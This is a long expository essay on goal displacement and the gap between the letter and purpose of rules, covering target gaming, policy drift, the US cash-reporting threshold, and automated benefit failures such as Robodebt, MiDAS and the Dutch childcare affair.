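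An audit helps only if it is thorough. In El Paso, Texas, state officials responded to concerns about tenth-grade enrollment with two "desk audits" from Austin and cleared the district both times. A federal investigation then reached the opposite conclusion, and a district leader, Lorenzo Garcia, went to prison, according to the Texas Observer's *El Paso's Bowie High School*. The English government had no systematic audit of the figures behind its star ratings. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to look, because they also benefited from good results.

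Finally, people need a way to meet the target honestly. Hospitals could hire staff and perform more operations. A teacher whose class was far below the national norm might see no legitimate way to get enough students through the exam by spring, and it was in such classes that cheating increased. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues suggest that targets may work where there is broad agreement that performance needs to improve, as there was about long waits.

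Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. English hospitals and Texas schools differ in too many ways for such a test, and a researcher who already knows which targets worked can always find some difference between them and the ones that failed. The explanations about exemptions and record-keeping have the best support, because Choi, as well as Jacob and Levitt, found that behavior varied with these factors within a single school system.

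### States that govern by numbers

The Soviet Union ran most of its economy on targets for about 60 years. Planners gave each enterprise a production target, and its managers' rewards depended on meeting it. Bevan and Hood, drawing on the economists Alec Nove and Joseph Berliner, write that because planners based next year's target on this year's output, a manager who did too well would face an impossible target later. As Nove put it, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

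Managers also neglected whatever the plan left out, above all quality. A mill judged by the tonnage of its sheet steel, for example, has reason to make the sheets too thick, while one judged by their area has reason to make them too thin. The mill reports its output accurately, but the customer can't use the steel. Bevan and Hood think the targets still had dramatic successes in the early decades, when the country industrialized rapidly. Counting tons probably served the planners better while the country was short of steel of any kind.

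The Soviet system lacked outsiders with a reason to object to gaming. The bodies that supervised an enterprise were interested in the same indicators as its managers, so they tolerated gaming or even encouraged it. England had semi-independent auditors and a parliamentary committee, which exposed the missed eye appointments.

China's leaders use economic statistics to evaluate provincial officials, which gives those officials a reason to exaggerate growth. In *Juking the Stats?*, Jeremy Wallace (2016) compared provinces' reported growth with their electricity figures, which normally move closely with output but attract less attention. The gap widened in years when a province's leadership changed. This fits the idea that officials inflate growth when it matters most for their careers, but it is not conclusive, because a province's economy can also shift toward activities that use less power.

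In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez used satellite images of lights at night to check the growth that governments reported. Cities and factories give off more light as an economy grows, and governments can't easily fake the images. Martínez found that the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a country whose economy grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

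Autocracies could instead have economies that produce less light for the same growth. Martínez checked for differences in economic structure, electrification and other factors, but they did not explain the result. His figures are national, however, so we cannot tell from them who did the exaggerating. If a dictator inflates growth to impress foreigners, that is not goal displacement. Wallace's provincial officials are better evidence of displacement, because their superiors wanted growth and the officials gave them exaggerated figures.

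Neither method can detect misdirected effort. If an official builds an unnecessary airport to raise his province's growth rate, the construction adds to GDP, and the terminal's electricity use and lights at night would also register as growth.

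## Letter and purpose when circumstances change

Suppose the school on the street with the 20-mile-per-hour limit moves half a mile away. The speed camera still fines drivers outside the empty building, while the children now cross a road where cars may legally drive at 40. The lower limit no longer protects the children, although everyone who applies it is doing what the town council asked. The Texas schools and the English ambulance services went wrong because people responded to a measure, but here nobody is gaming the rule or chasing a count.

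### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers usually discuss the gap between a rule's words and its purpose using an imaginary ban on vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, wrote that such a ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but that its wording leaves open whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. He called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. An official can apply the rule to core cases without asking what it ought to achieve, but has to make a choice in penumbral cases, and a sound choice depends on some view of what the law ought to be. Hart thought doubtful cases would always arise, because invention and nature keep producing new variants of familiar things.

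His American opponent, Lon Fuller, argued that even the core was not so simple. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Neighbors who find it ugly cite the ban on vehicles. Fuller thought nobody could say whether the ban covered the truck without asking what the ban was for. He argued that cars seem easy only because a noisy car would defeat any plausible purpose of the ban, such as quiet or pedestrian safety.

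Fuller added a second example, a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man nods off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. Another settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law applies to the passenger but not to the man with the blanket. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law.

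Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) prefers the station example, because a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, whereas the man in the station is certainly asleep. Schauer also thinks Fuller's theory of language undercut his own case. The memorial is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" covers trucks before anyone asks about the purpose of the ban. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have cited the ban. The words of a rule therefore settle many cases without any appeal to its purpose, and some of the results are bad.

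Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could use purpose as well as wording to decide which cases are clear. On Schauer's reading, the remaining dispute was whether law has to work this way, as Fuller believed, or merely can. American courts have sometimes followed purpose and sometimes wording. In 1889 New York's highest court stopped Elmer Palmer from inheriting from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. In 1985 the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" literally, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st.

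Hart seems right that the words of a rule are often enough to enforce it. A guard who has never heard why the park bans vehicles can still turn away a family in a pickup truck. But he cannot tell that turning away the memorial might be a mistake, because it would be a mistake only in light of the rule's purpose. The camera outside the empty school has the same limitation.

### Why follow a rule that gives the wrong answer?

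Every rule produces some mistakes of this kind. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization about what usually serves some purpose. Lawmakers who want responsible drivers set a minimum age of sixteen, although they know age and responsibility don't match exactly. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and, taken literally, admits a bear. When the school moved, the speed limit became over-inclusive on one street and under-inclusive on another.

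Schauer reserves the word "rule" for a generalization that officials follow even in cases where it gives the wrong result. If they dropped it in those cases, it would be only a rule of thumb. Following a rule to the wrong result sounds perverse, and Schauer knows that it needs a defense.

The usual defense of rules is that they make decisions predictable, as Weber's capitalists wanted. Schauer accepts that predictability is sometimes a virtue but thinks writers often overstate it. He relies more on distrust of the enforcer's judgment. A police officer may be convinced, perhaps rightly, that bugging a suspect without the required court order would prevent a serious crime. But officers who are free to make that decision will sometimes be wrong, and they will probably underestimate how often. A procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one that produces ten, even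 if each of the six looks silly when it happens.

Schauer also defends rules as a way to divide power. The U.S. Constitution lets people become senators at thirty. Even if Congress correctly judged that thirty-five now comes closer to the maturity the framers had in mind, it would have no authority to change the age by itself. Schauer treats the Constitution's guarantee of a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars the same way. Twenty dollars was worth far more in 1791, but a court that adjusted the figure for inflation would be revising the rule rather than applying it.

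Schauer thinks how strictly officials should follow rules depends on the institution, the country and the era. He describes American law as a compromise in which officials presume that a rule governs but check quickly for strong reasons against applying it, without reopening the whole question each time.

However, his comparison of error rates can go out of date. Suppose circumstances change until following the rule leads to fifteen mistakes in a thousand, while officials who use their own judgment still make ten. Distrust of officials then no longer justifies strictness. The argument about power still holds, but it only concerns who should fix the rule. An official who isn't allowed to update a rule depends on somebody else to do it, as the naturalization clerks who turned down Balchen depended on Congress.

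### What rules and standards cost

In "Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis" (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. He distinguished them by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55, while a court decides what a standard requires afterward, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Montana had such a standard, which required drivers to be "reasonable" and "prudent", until its supreme court struck it down in 1998.

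A rule takes more effort to make than a standard, because someone has to work out the right speed in advance, but less effort to use. Under a standard, each driver has to guess what a court would accept, and the court has to judge each case. Kaplow concluded that rules take less effort overall where the same situation comes up often, and standards where cases are rare or very different from one another.

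In an invented example, lawmakers can spend $1,000,000 on research to write a rule or $100,000 to pass a standard. Each case then costs $10 to decide under the rule and $100 under the standard. The rule saves $90 a case, so it recovers its extra $900,000 cost after 10,000 cases.

This calculation assumes that the research remains valid. If the lawmakers have to spend another million every five years to keep the rule up to date, the rule needs about 11,000 more cases in each later period to justify the expense. They can save the million by leaving the rule alone, but then the burden falls on the people who live under the outdated rule.

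### Policy drift

Political scientists call the result policy drift, a change in a rule's effects caused by changed circumstances while the rule stays the same. The American political scientist Jacob Hacker made the idea prominent in "Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State" (2004). Scholars comparing statutes and budgets over time had found that the American welfare state survived the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s largely intact. Hacker thought this method missed most of what had happened. Jobs and families had become less stable and employers had cut back on insurance, so programs built for older risks covered a shrinking share of the risks that could ruin a household, although no legislature had voted for that change.

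The federal minimum wage is a simpler case. It stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 through 2025, while consumer prices rose by about half. An hour's pay at that wage bought about a third less in 2025 than in 2009, even though every employer who paid it had followed the letter of the law.

Drift is sometimes deliberate. People who dislike a program but lack the votes to repeal it can often block attempts to update it, which is easier and attracts less attention. Hacker expected drift mainly where a policy is hard to amend and the officials who run it have little freedom to adapt it. Strict enforcement takes away that freedom, leaving formal amendment as the only protection against drift.

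In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen listed drift as one of several ways institutions change gradually. They argued that people have to keep adjusting an institution as the world around it changes, or the institution will not stay the same. They distinguished drift from conversion, in which people turn an existing institution to new purposes. The distinction matters for goal displacement because drift can happen even when everyone's aims stay the same.

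When legislators leave a number in a law unchanged for decades, it can be hard to tell whether they chose to. They may have forgotten it or failed to agree on a new one, or they may like the effect it now has.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and a Treasury regulation of 1972, which didn't tie the threshold to prices. The official consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972 and about 322 in 2025, so the same purchasing power in 2025 would take

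$10,000 × 322 / 41.8 ≈ $77,000.

The answer depends on the starting year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants less financial reporting, lists 1945, 1970 and 1972 as options, including 1945 because of reporting during the Second World War. The fairest is 1972, when the regulation set the threshold, though 1970, the year of the act, gives a similar result.

| Starting year | $10,000 in that year's money, at 2025 prices |
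|---|---|
| 1970 | $83,000 |
| 1972 | $77,000 |
| 1985 | $30,000 |
| 2001 | $18,000 |

A restaurant that took $1,500 in cash over a weekend in 1972 would now take about $11,500 for the same meals if its prices had risen with inflation. Its bank would have to report the deposit, unless it had exempted the restaurant as a regular customer. The owner, the bank and the Treasury have not changed what they do, but a rule that once applied to unusually large sums now covers an ordinary weekend's takings.

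Businesses filed more than 16 million reports in 2006, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, and the Treasury counted nearly 21 million in fiscal year 2023. Economic growth explains part of the increase, so these counts do not isolate the effect of inflation. Comparisons with the 1970s are even less reliable, because many banks failed to file until the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty in 1985 to breaking the rule. The GAO provided a better guide in 2024, when it estimated that adjusting the threshold every year would have cut recent filings by at least 90 percent.

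As of mid-September 2026, the law had not changed. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that his department was working on higher thresholds. He also wanted to give banks credit for how long they had known a customer. He was answering the committee's chairman, French Hill, who had called the thresholds decades old and said that a Treasury report to Congress on updating them was five years overdue.

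Bills in Congress would also raise the threshold. ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026) reports that the committee voted 30 to 24 in January for a bill that would set the threshold at $30,000, and the U.S. Senate (2025) has a similar bill. The amendment text from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) would have the Treasury adjust the threshold for changes in consumer prices every five years. With inflation of 3 percent a year, the threshold would lose about 14 percent of its value before each adjustment, so drift would continue on a small scale. Setting the threshold at $30,000 would restore it only to roughly its value in the mid-1980s.

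Whether the extra reports are a failure depends on what they are for. If Congress wanted to alert investigators to unusual sums, a threshold that catches a restaurant's weekend takings does this badly. But investigators may also want records they can search later, once they have a suspect. Carole House, a former White House official, argues in *Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee on modernizing illicit finance* that tracing drug money and recovering stolen funds depend on having certain financial activity documented and available to people with lawful authority. She does not defend the $10,000 figure in particular, and she accepts that the burden and the loss of privacy matter. But if the reports serve the purpose she describes, a larger archive could be useful even if investigators never open most of it.

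### Three meanings of a lost purpose

People who say that the cash-reporting rule has lost its purpose may mean that it suits current conditions less well than it used to. This is true of the threshold if the aim was to single out unusual sums, and it can happen without anyone's goals changing.

They may instead mean that the people who apply the rule now work toward a different goal, which is goal displacement. In a June 2026 letter described by the law firm Orrick (2026), members of Congress complained that enforcement stresses process over outcomes and pushes banks to spend money on "liability mitigation" instead of on finding risky customers. If the members are right, bank staff resemble Blau's insecure officials, who protected themselves by doing well on whatever their superiors checked. The letter is weak evidence, since its signers were campaigning for lighter rules.

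Finally, someone with the authority may have revised the purpose. The 1970 act was meant to help criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and in 2001 Congress added intelligence work against terrorism. Congress expanded the original goal openly, much as the March of Dimes openly took up birth defects, so a bank that now looks for terrorist financing has not lost sight of that goal.

Officials can also revise a rule while keeping its purpose. In 2025 the Treasury ordered some money-transfer businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash-backed transfers of $200 or more. Six months later it raised the threshold to $1,000 and extended the order to whole counties, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. The Treasury can evidently change a reporting threshold quickly when it wants to, so the unchanged $10,000 threshold is harder to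 explain as an oversight.

One way to separate drift from displacement is to ask what would happen if the Treasury raised the threshold to $77,000. If the outdated number is the whole problem, banks would file far fewer reports and could use the time to look for criminals. If bank staff have come to care mainly about avoiding blame, they would file fewer of these reports but probably find other paperwork to protect themselves. Drift could also cause displacement, because a clerk who files hundreds of pointless reports may stop thinking about crime and concentrate on filing them on time. That seems plausible, but showing it would take a study of the clerks.

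### What perfect compliance can hide

A bank that filed every required report in 1972 and again in 2025 would have a compliance rate of 100 percent in both years, even though the reporting threshold fell by 87 percent in real terms over that period. An auditor who checked only whether the bank had obeyed the rule would find nothing wrong. Stricter enforcement would leave the dollar threshold unchanged and only ensure that banks reported all the additional transactions it now covers.

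Someone therefore has to check whether the reports are useful as well as whether banks file them. Anthony (2026), testifying for the Cato Institute at the same hearing as House, complained of "a complete lack of oversight" on the government's side of the system. He opposes the reporting regime, but its supporters would share this concern because they also need to know which reports help.

Discretion can supply some of this information. If officials may grant exceptions but must record them, a growing number of exceptions is a sign that the rule fits badly. An enforcer that never makes exceptions produces no such record. But discretion can also prolong a bad rule. The doctors who admitted veterans on paper to treat them made the ban on outpatient care more bearable, and so perhaps easier to leave in place.

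Strict enforcement sometimes gets a bad rule changed. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied the Endangered Species Act literally to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish from a nearly finished dam. The majority conceded that this would cost the public a great deal, and Congress amended the act the same year. The dam had powerful supporters, whereas an unnecessary cash report does little harm by itself, and the people it harms may not know that anyone filed it.

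Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*, reports that lawmakers from both parties pressed for a higher threshold in July 2026, more than fifty years after the regulation was introduced. Banks complained for much of that time, and they are far better organized than most people subject to an outdated rule.

People whom a rule wrongly catches are also more likely to complain than people it fails to protect. Drivers fined outside the empty school have a reason to write to the council, which might lift the limit within a month. On the road where the children now cross, a car doing 40 breaks no rule, so the camera does not record it.

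## Benefit and debt decisions made by fixed computer rules

A speed camera is a very small rules engine. Since the 1960s, governments have built much larger ones to decide who gets a student grant or who has to pay back an unemployment benefit. Some of these systems have sent false demands for money to tens or hundreds of thousands of people. In two of the best-documented failures, the software's rules violated the law they were meant to implement. In a third, officials and judges, more than the software, applied the law too literally.

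### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge each case with the discretion Lipsky described. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they fill in fixed electronic forms and the software makes or steers most decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and the key staff are the people who design the system.

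Dutch student grants were automated in stages. Officials once estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But an agency that automates one step has to standardize the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and staff typed information from forms into the computer. Once students began entering their own data, these typing jobs started to disappear too.

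Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. A new system then sent camera data to a central collection agency, which issued a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, even if a sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the system's designers, who have to turn vague legal terms into exact conditions. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm based on a reading that an administrative court later rejected. Because the software applies one reading to everyone, a designer's misreading affects every case under that rule, while a caseworker's affects only the cases she handles.

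Laws written as "if this, then that" are much easier to automate than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. Bovens and Zouridis worried about "digital rigidity", in which software omits facts that matter to a fair decision because it has no field for them. They proposed that agencies publish their decision trees and that laws include hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust.

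Later researchers doubted that discretion moves so neatly. Frans Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar argued in 2007 that computerization tends to hide officials' discretion rather than remove it, because someone still decides what data to enter. Aurélien Buffat concluded in 2015 that technology is only one influence on discretion and can also give frontline workers new ways to use it. Bovens and Zouridis had limited their claim to agencies that process standard cases in bulk, excluding teaching and nursing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) updated the account to cover organizations that use data science to decide where to intervene.

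The account can also make the designer sound like the person in charge, which is a more important weakness here. A programmer may choose how to define travel expenses, but ministers and senior managers usually decide what a system is for, how much money it must save and whether to keep it running after complaints.

### Robodebt

Australia pays working-age benefits by the fortnight, based on what a person earns in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported when they claimed, going back to the 2010–11 financial year, with annual earnings from the tax office. Explaining a discrepancy often meant finding payslips that were several years old. If someone could not explain it, the department divided the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits above the amount this average allowed.

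A simplified example with invented figures shows what could go wrong. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. The benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. Mia earns nothing while she is claiming, so she correctly receives 13 × $600 = $7,800. Her earnings for the year come to $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been

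$600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200.

The calculation makes it look as if the department overpaid her by $400 a fortnight. The department bills her 13 × $400 = $5,200, although she owes nothing.

Ben earns $1,000 every fortnight of the same year, claims the benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hides his wages. He does owe $5,200. His annual earnings and benefit payments are identical to Mia's, so any calculation that uses only those figures would give the same result for both. Averaging estimates fortnightly income reasonably well for people with steady pay, but poorly for casual workers and people who have just lost a job, who are the people likely to claim.

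Australia's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission on the scheme, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

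The method was also illegal, because the law required actual income for each fortnight, which averaging only estimated. An enforcer that strictly followed the statute would have refused to raise these debts, but the software was following, exactly, instructions that contradicted it.

People were responsible for that. The Robodebt scheme began as a budget measure, and the government expected it to save more than a billion dollars. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal went to the cabinet as needing no new legislation. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, recounts that the government kept the scheme until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016.

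Some officials never lost sight of the purpose. Colleen Taylor, who worked on debt compliance, warned senior managers in 2017 that the department was raising false debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal also struck down averaging in numerous cases. The department did not appeal these decisions to the second tier, whose rulings are published, so it could keep losing individual cases without a public precedent that would have threatened the whole scheme.

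This looks like proxy fixation by the people in charge, who pursued recovered money instead of correct payments. Some ministers may have wanted savings from the start, but this still seems to be goal displacement, because the department's legal duty was to pay people what they were entitled to, and recovering money they did not owe cannot serve that duty.

The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The following year it settled a class action for $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts. In September 2025, after lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the royal commission, it agreed to pay victims another $475 million.

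### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with wages and also accused people of fraud. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The agency was under financial pressure. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), it had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor general had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

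MiDAS looked for mismatches between employers' records and people's claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system took the income an employer reported for a quarter and spread it over every week, even for people who had truthfully reported weeks without income. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire to answer within ten days. Certain answers, or failure to return the questionnaire, led to a finding of fraud, according to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*

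Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no evidence of intent and relied instead on a mismatch in the data and the claimant's failure to respond. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) gives the penalty for fraud as 400 percent. Someone who received $1,000 too much through an honest mistake would owe $1,000 if the agency treated it as a mistake, but $5,000 plus interest if the agency called it fraud.

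The state later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results:

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

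The state reversed roughly 44,000 of 62,784 findings. An earlier and better-known figure is the 93 percent error rate that the Associated Press (2017) attributed to a state review of cases the computer had decided alone. Gilman repeats that rate and writes that MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement, but by the state's count, investigators took part in over a third of the reviewed cases.

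In most of the reversals, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so MiDAS was considerably better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. Robodebt failed differently, because people often did not owe the debts at all, though this also happened in some Michigan cases.

The investigators' record deserves more attention than it usually gets. One might conclude from the table that human review cut the error rate in half, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and the referred cases may have been stronger to begin with. Even so, the state reversed nearly half of them. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the main reason partway through the review. In 72 percent of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged wages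 over a quarter, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. A person who checks a computer's work using the same faulty rule will approve many of the same mistakes. (Some of these claimants may have been overpaid after all, because the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures.)

Bovens and Zouridis cited a Dutch study in which most errors occurred where software gave officials incomplete support, because the officials relied on it too much. They suggested that the screen-level bureaucracy, in which the official is partly in charge, might be the worst of the three arrangements.

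The agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015, 22 months after the launch. Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014, and the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It later admitted that he had been eligible all along. The state returned his money but fought his claim for damages for years. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages for such violations of their constitutional rights. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement three months later.

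Hardly anyone was held personally responsible for MiDAS. The federal appeals court granted immunity to the last two supervisors in the *Cahoo* case because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this procedure was inadequate. Gilman argues more broadly that individual hearings cannot fix a fault built into a whole system. The MiDAS appeals support her argument, since the backlog exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

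She also concedes that fraud has become a serious problem, with thefts of unemployment benefits during the pandemic estimated at $100 billion to $135 billion, so agencies still have to look for it. Michigan is still automating. After a separate lawsuit over the collection of overpayments, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2025) announced a replacement computer system. The agency says the system will send notices in plain language and automate the handling of protests and appeals. This could make it easier for people to object, provided that someone reads their objections.

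### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents who paid for childcare could claim much of the cost from the tax administration and had to pay the rest themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, officials often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. For example, if care cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000 and a mother could prove payments of €9,800, this all-or-nothing rule would reclaim the full €8,000. A proportionate rule would reclaim only €160, because she had proved 98 percent of the cost.

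Such demands drove many families into poverty. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned a month later. By then it was clear that the affair had harmed tens of thousands of parents.

An algorithm played a part in the affair, which people often describe as an algorithm scandal. From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, the model learned from past cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and how officials had to review the selected parents without knowing why it had picked them. Officials also targeted whole groups without the model, for example by stopping payments to parents who used a childminding agency they suspected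 of fraud.

The model and the group investigations did much to determine which parents suffered, and the strict rule made the suffering so severe. If officials had chosen parents by lottery but kept the all-or-nothing rule, the mother in the example would still have owed €8,000, though parents with foreign passports would have faced no greater risk than others. If officials had kept the biased model but reclaimed only the unproven share, she would have owed €160, though the selection would still have been discriminatory.

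That rule was a human interpretation of the law. The tax administration argued that the statute left it no choice, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed for most of the 2010s. Its judges had access to individual files and to lawyers who could explain the consequences. In October 2019, although the wording of the law had not changed, the court reversed its position and held that officials could reduce a benefit proportionally and weigh a parent's interests before demanding repayment. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

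So the letter of the law was less fixed than everyone had claimed. It is hard to know why the judges held to it. They may have felt, like Merton's officials, that the rule was binding, or thought that softening it was Parliament's job. Politicians had given them reason for the second view. Parliament had passed the law without a general hardship clause and added one only in 2020, eighteen years after Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses. A fraud by Bulgarian gangs that became a scandal in 2013 had also led politicians to demand toughness.

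Warnings failed here, as they had in Australia. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had treated parents in one of the group investigations wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The parliamentary committee blamed ministers, Parliament, the tax administration and the courts. A later parliamentary inquiry into the state's treatment of suspected fraud, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), criticized all of them just as strongly.

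This comparison complicates the worry that machines will follow the letter of a rule and lose its purpose, because the clearest of the three examples involved trained judges, who could have used discretion but for years believed they had none. A rules engine would not necessarily have done better. If someone had programmed the all-or-nothing rule, the software would have reclaimed the same €8,000. Arguments in court would not have changed how the software applied the rule, whereas the Council of State could change its interpretation, although it was slow to do so.

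### What fixed rules improve

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how automation usually turns out. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them.

Automation can also get money or services to people who would never have applied. In 2008 Wisconsin used existing records to enroll tens of thousands of people in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which spared them the work of applying. Pamela Herd and colleagues concluded in 2013 that automatic enrollment and simpler procedures had raised take-up. Indiana's automation instead left applicants with less help, because call centers and online applications replaced caseworkers. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer estimated in 2023 that food stamp enrollment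 fell by about 15 percent within a year in the affected counties.

Fixed rules can also make treatment more equal. The student grant system that replaced the old Dutch officials did not treat girls differently because they could sew. In Chicago, Wenfei Xu and colleagues (2024) compared speed camera tickets with police stops on the same streets. On a street where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 percent of the camera tickets but made up about 70 percent of police stops. This comparison covers only drivers who passed the cameras, and a city can still place its cameras unfairly. ProPublica found in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority-Black and Hispanic ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas.

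Mistakes made by a computer can be easier to undo than mistakes made by officials. Robodebt had used the same unlawful method on everyone, so the Australian government could identify the affected debts from its own records and refund hundreds of thousands of people without examining each person's circumstances. Michigan could list every fraud case from its 22 months and review them all within about two years. The Dutch government had to reconstruct what had happened to each family, because officials had treated parents harshly for different reasons and often kept poor files. It was still doing this in 2025.

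## How the governed game a fixed rule, and what enforcers can do

Robodebt and MiDAS billed many people who had reported their earnings honestly. A fixed rule can also wrongly let through people who have learned what it checks. Teachers and hospital managers gamed the targets their superiors set for them, and the public can game a rule that decides whether they get a loan, a license or a benefit. The drivers who brake for the speed camera and speed up again beside the school gate are a simple case.

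### A pass mark that applicants can see

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people and has to stick to it. Contestant reads the rule and may then spend money or effort to change what Jury sees. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything. The paper gives the example of a school choosing its students. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, but if the school selected students by the number of books at home, parents could fill their attics with books nobody reads.

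Suppose a licensing office wants to pass everyone whose true ability is at least 60 out of 100, and sets the pass mark at 60. An applicant gains 10 by passing and loses 1 for each false point added to their score. Someone truly at 55 loses 5 to gain 10. Someone at 50 breaks even, and we assume that people who break even also inflate their scores. Everyone at 50 or above therefore passes.

If the office expects this, it can set the pass mark at 70. Nobody below 60 can then afford enough false points to pass, while someone at 60 can just afford the ten they need. The office again passes exactly the people it wanted, but qualified applicants below 70 now fail unless they buy false points. An applicant truly at 65, for example, has to buy five. With one applicant at every whole mark, applicants spend a total of 55 on false points under either pass mark (10 + 9 + … + 1), but the higher mark shifts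 that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

The higher mark also works only if faking is equally hard for everyone. Suppose some applicants can fake 25 points because each false point takes them only 0.4 of the usual resources. With the mark at 70, they pass with a true score of 45. If the office raises the mark to 85 to keep out those below 60, the other applicants, who can fake only 10 points, need a true score of 75, so no single mark is right for both groups.

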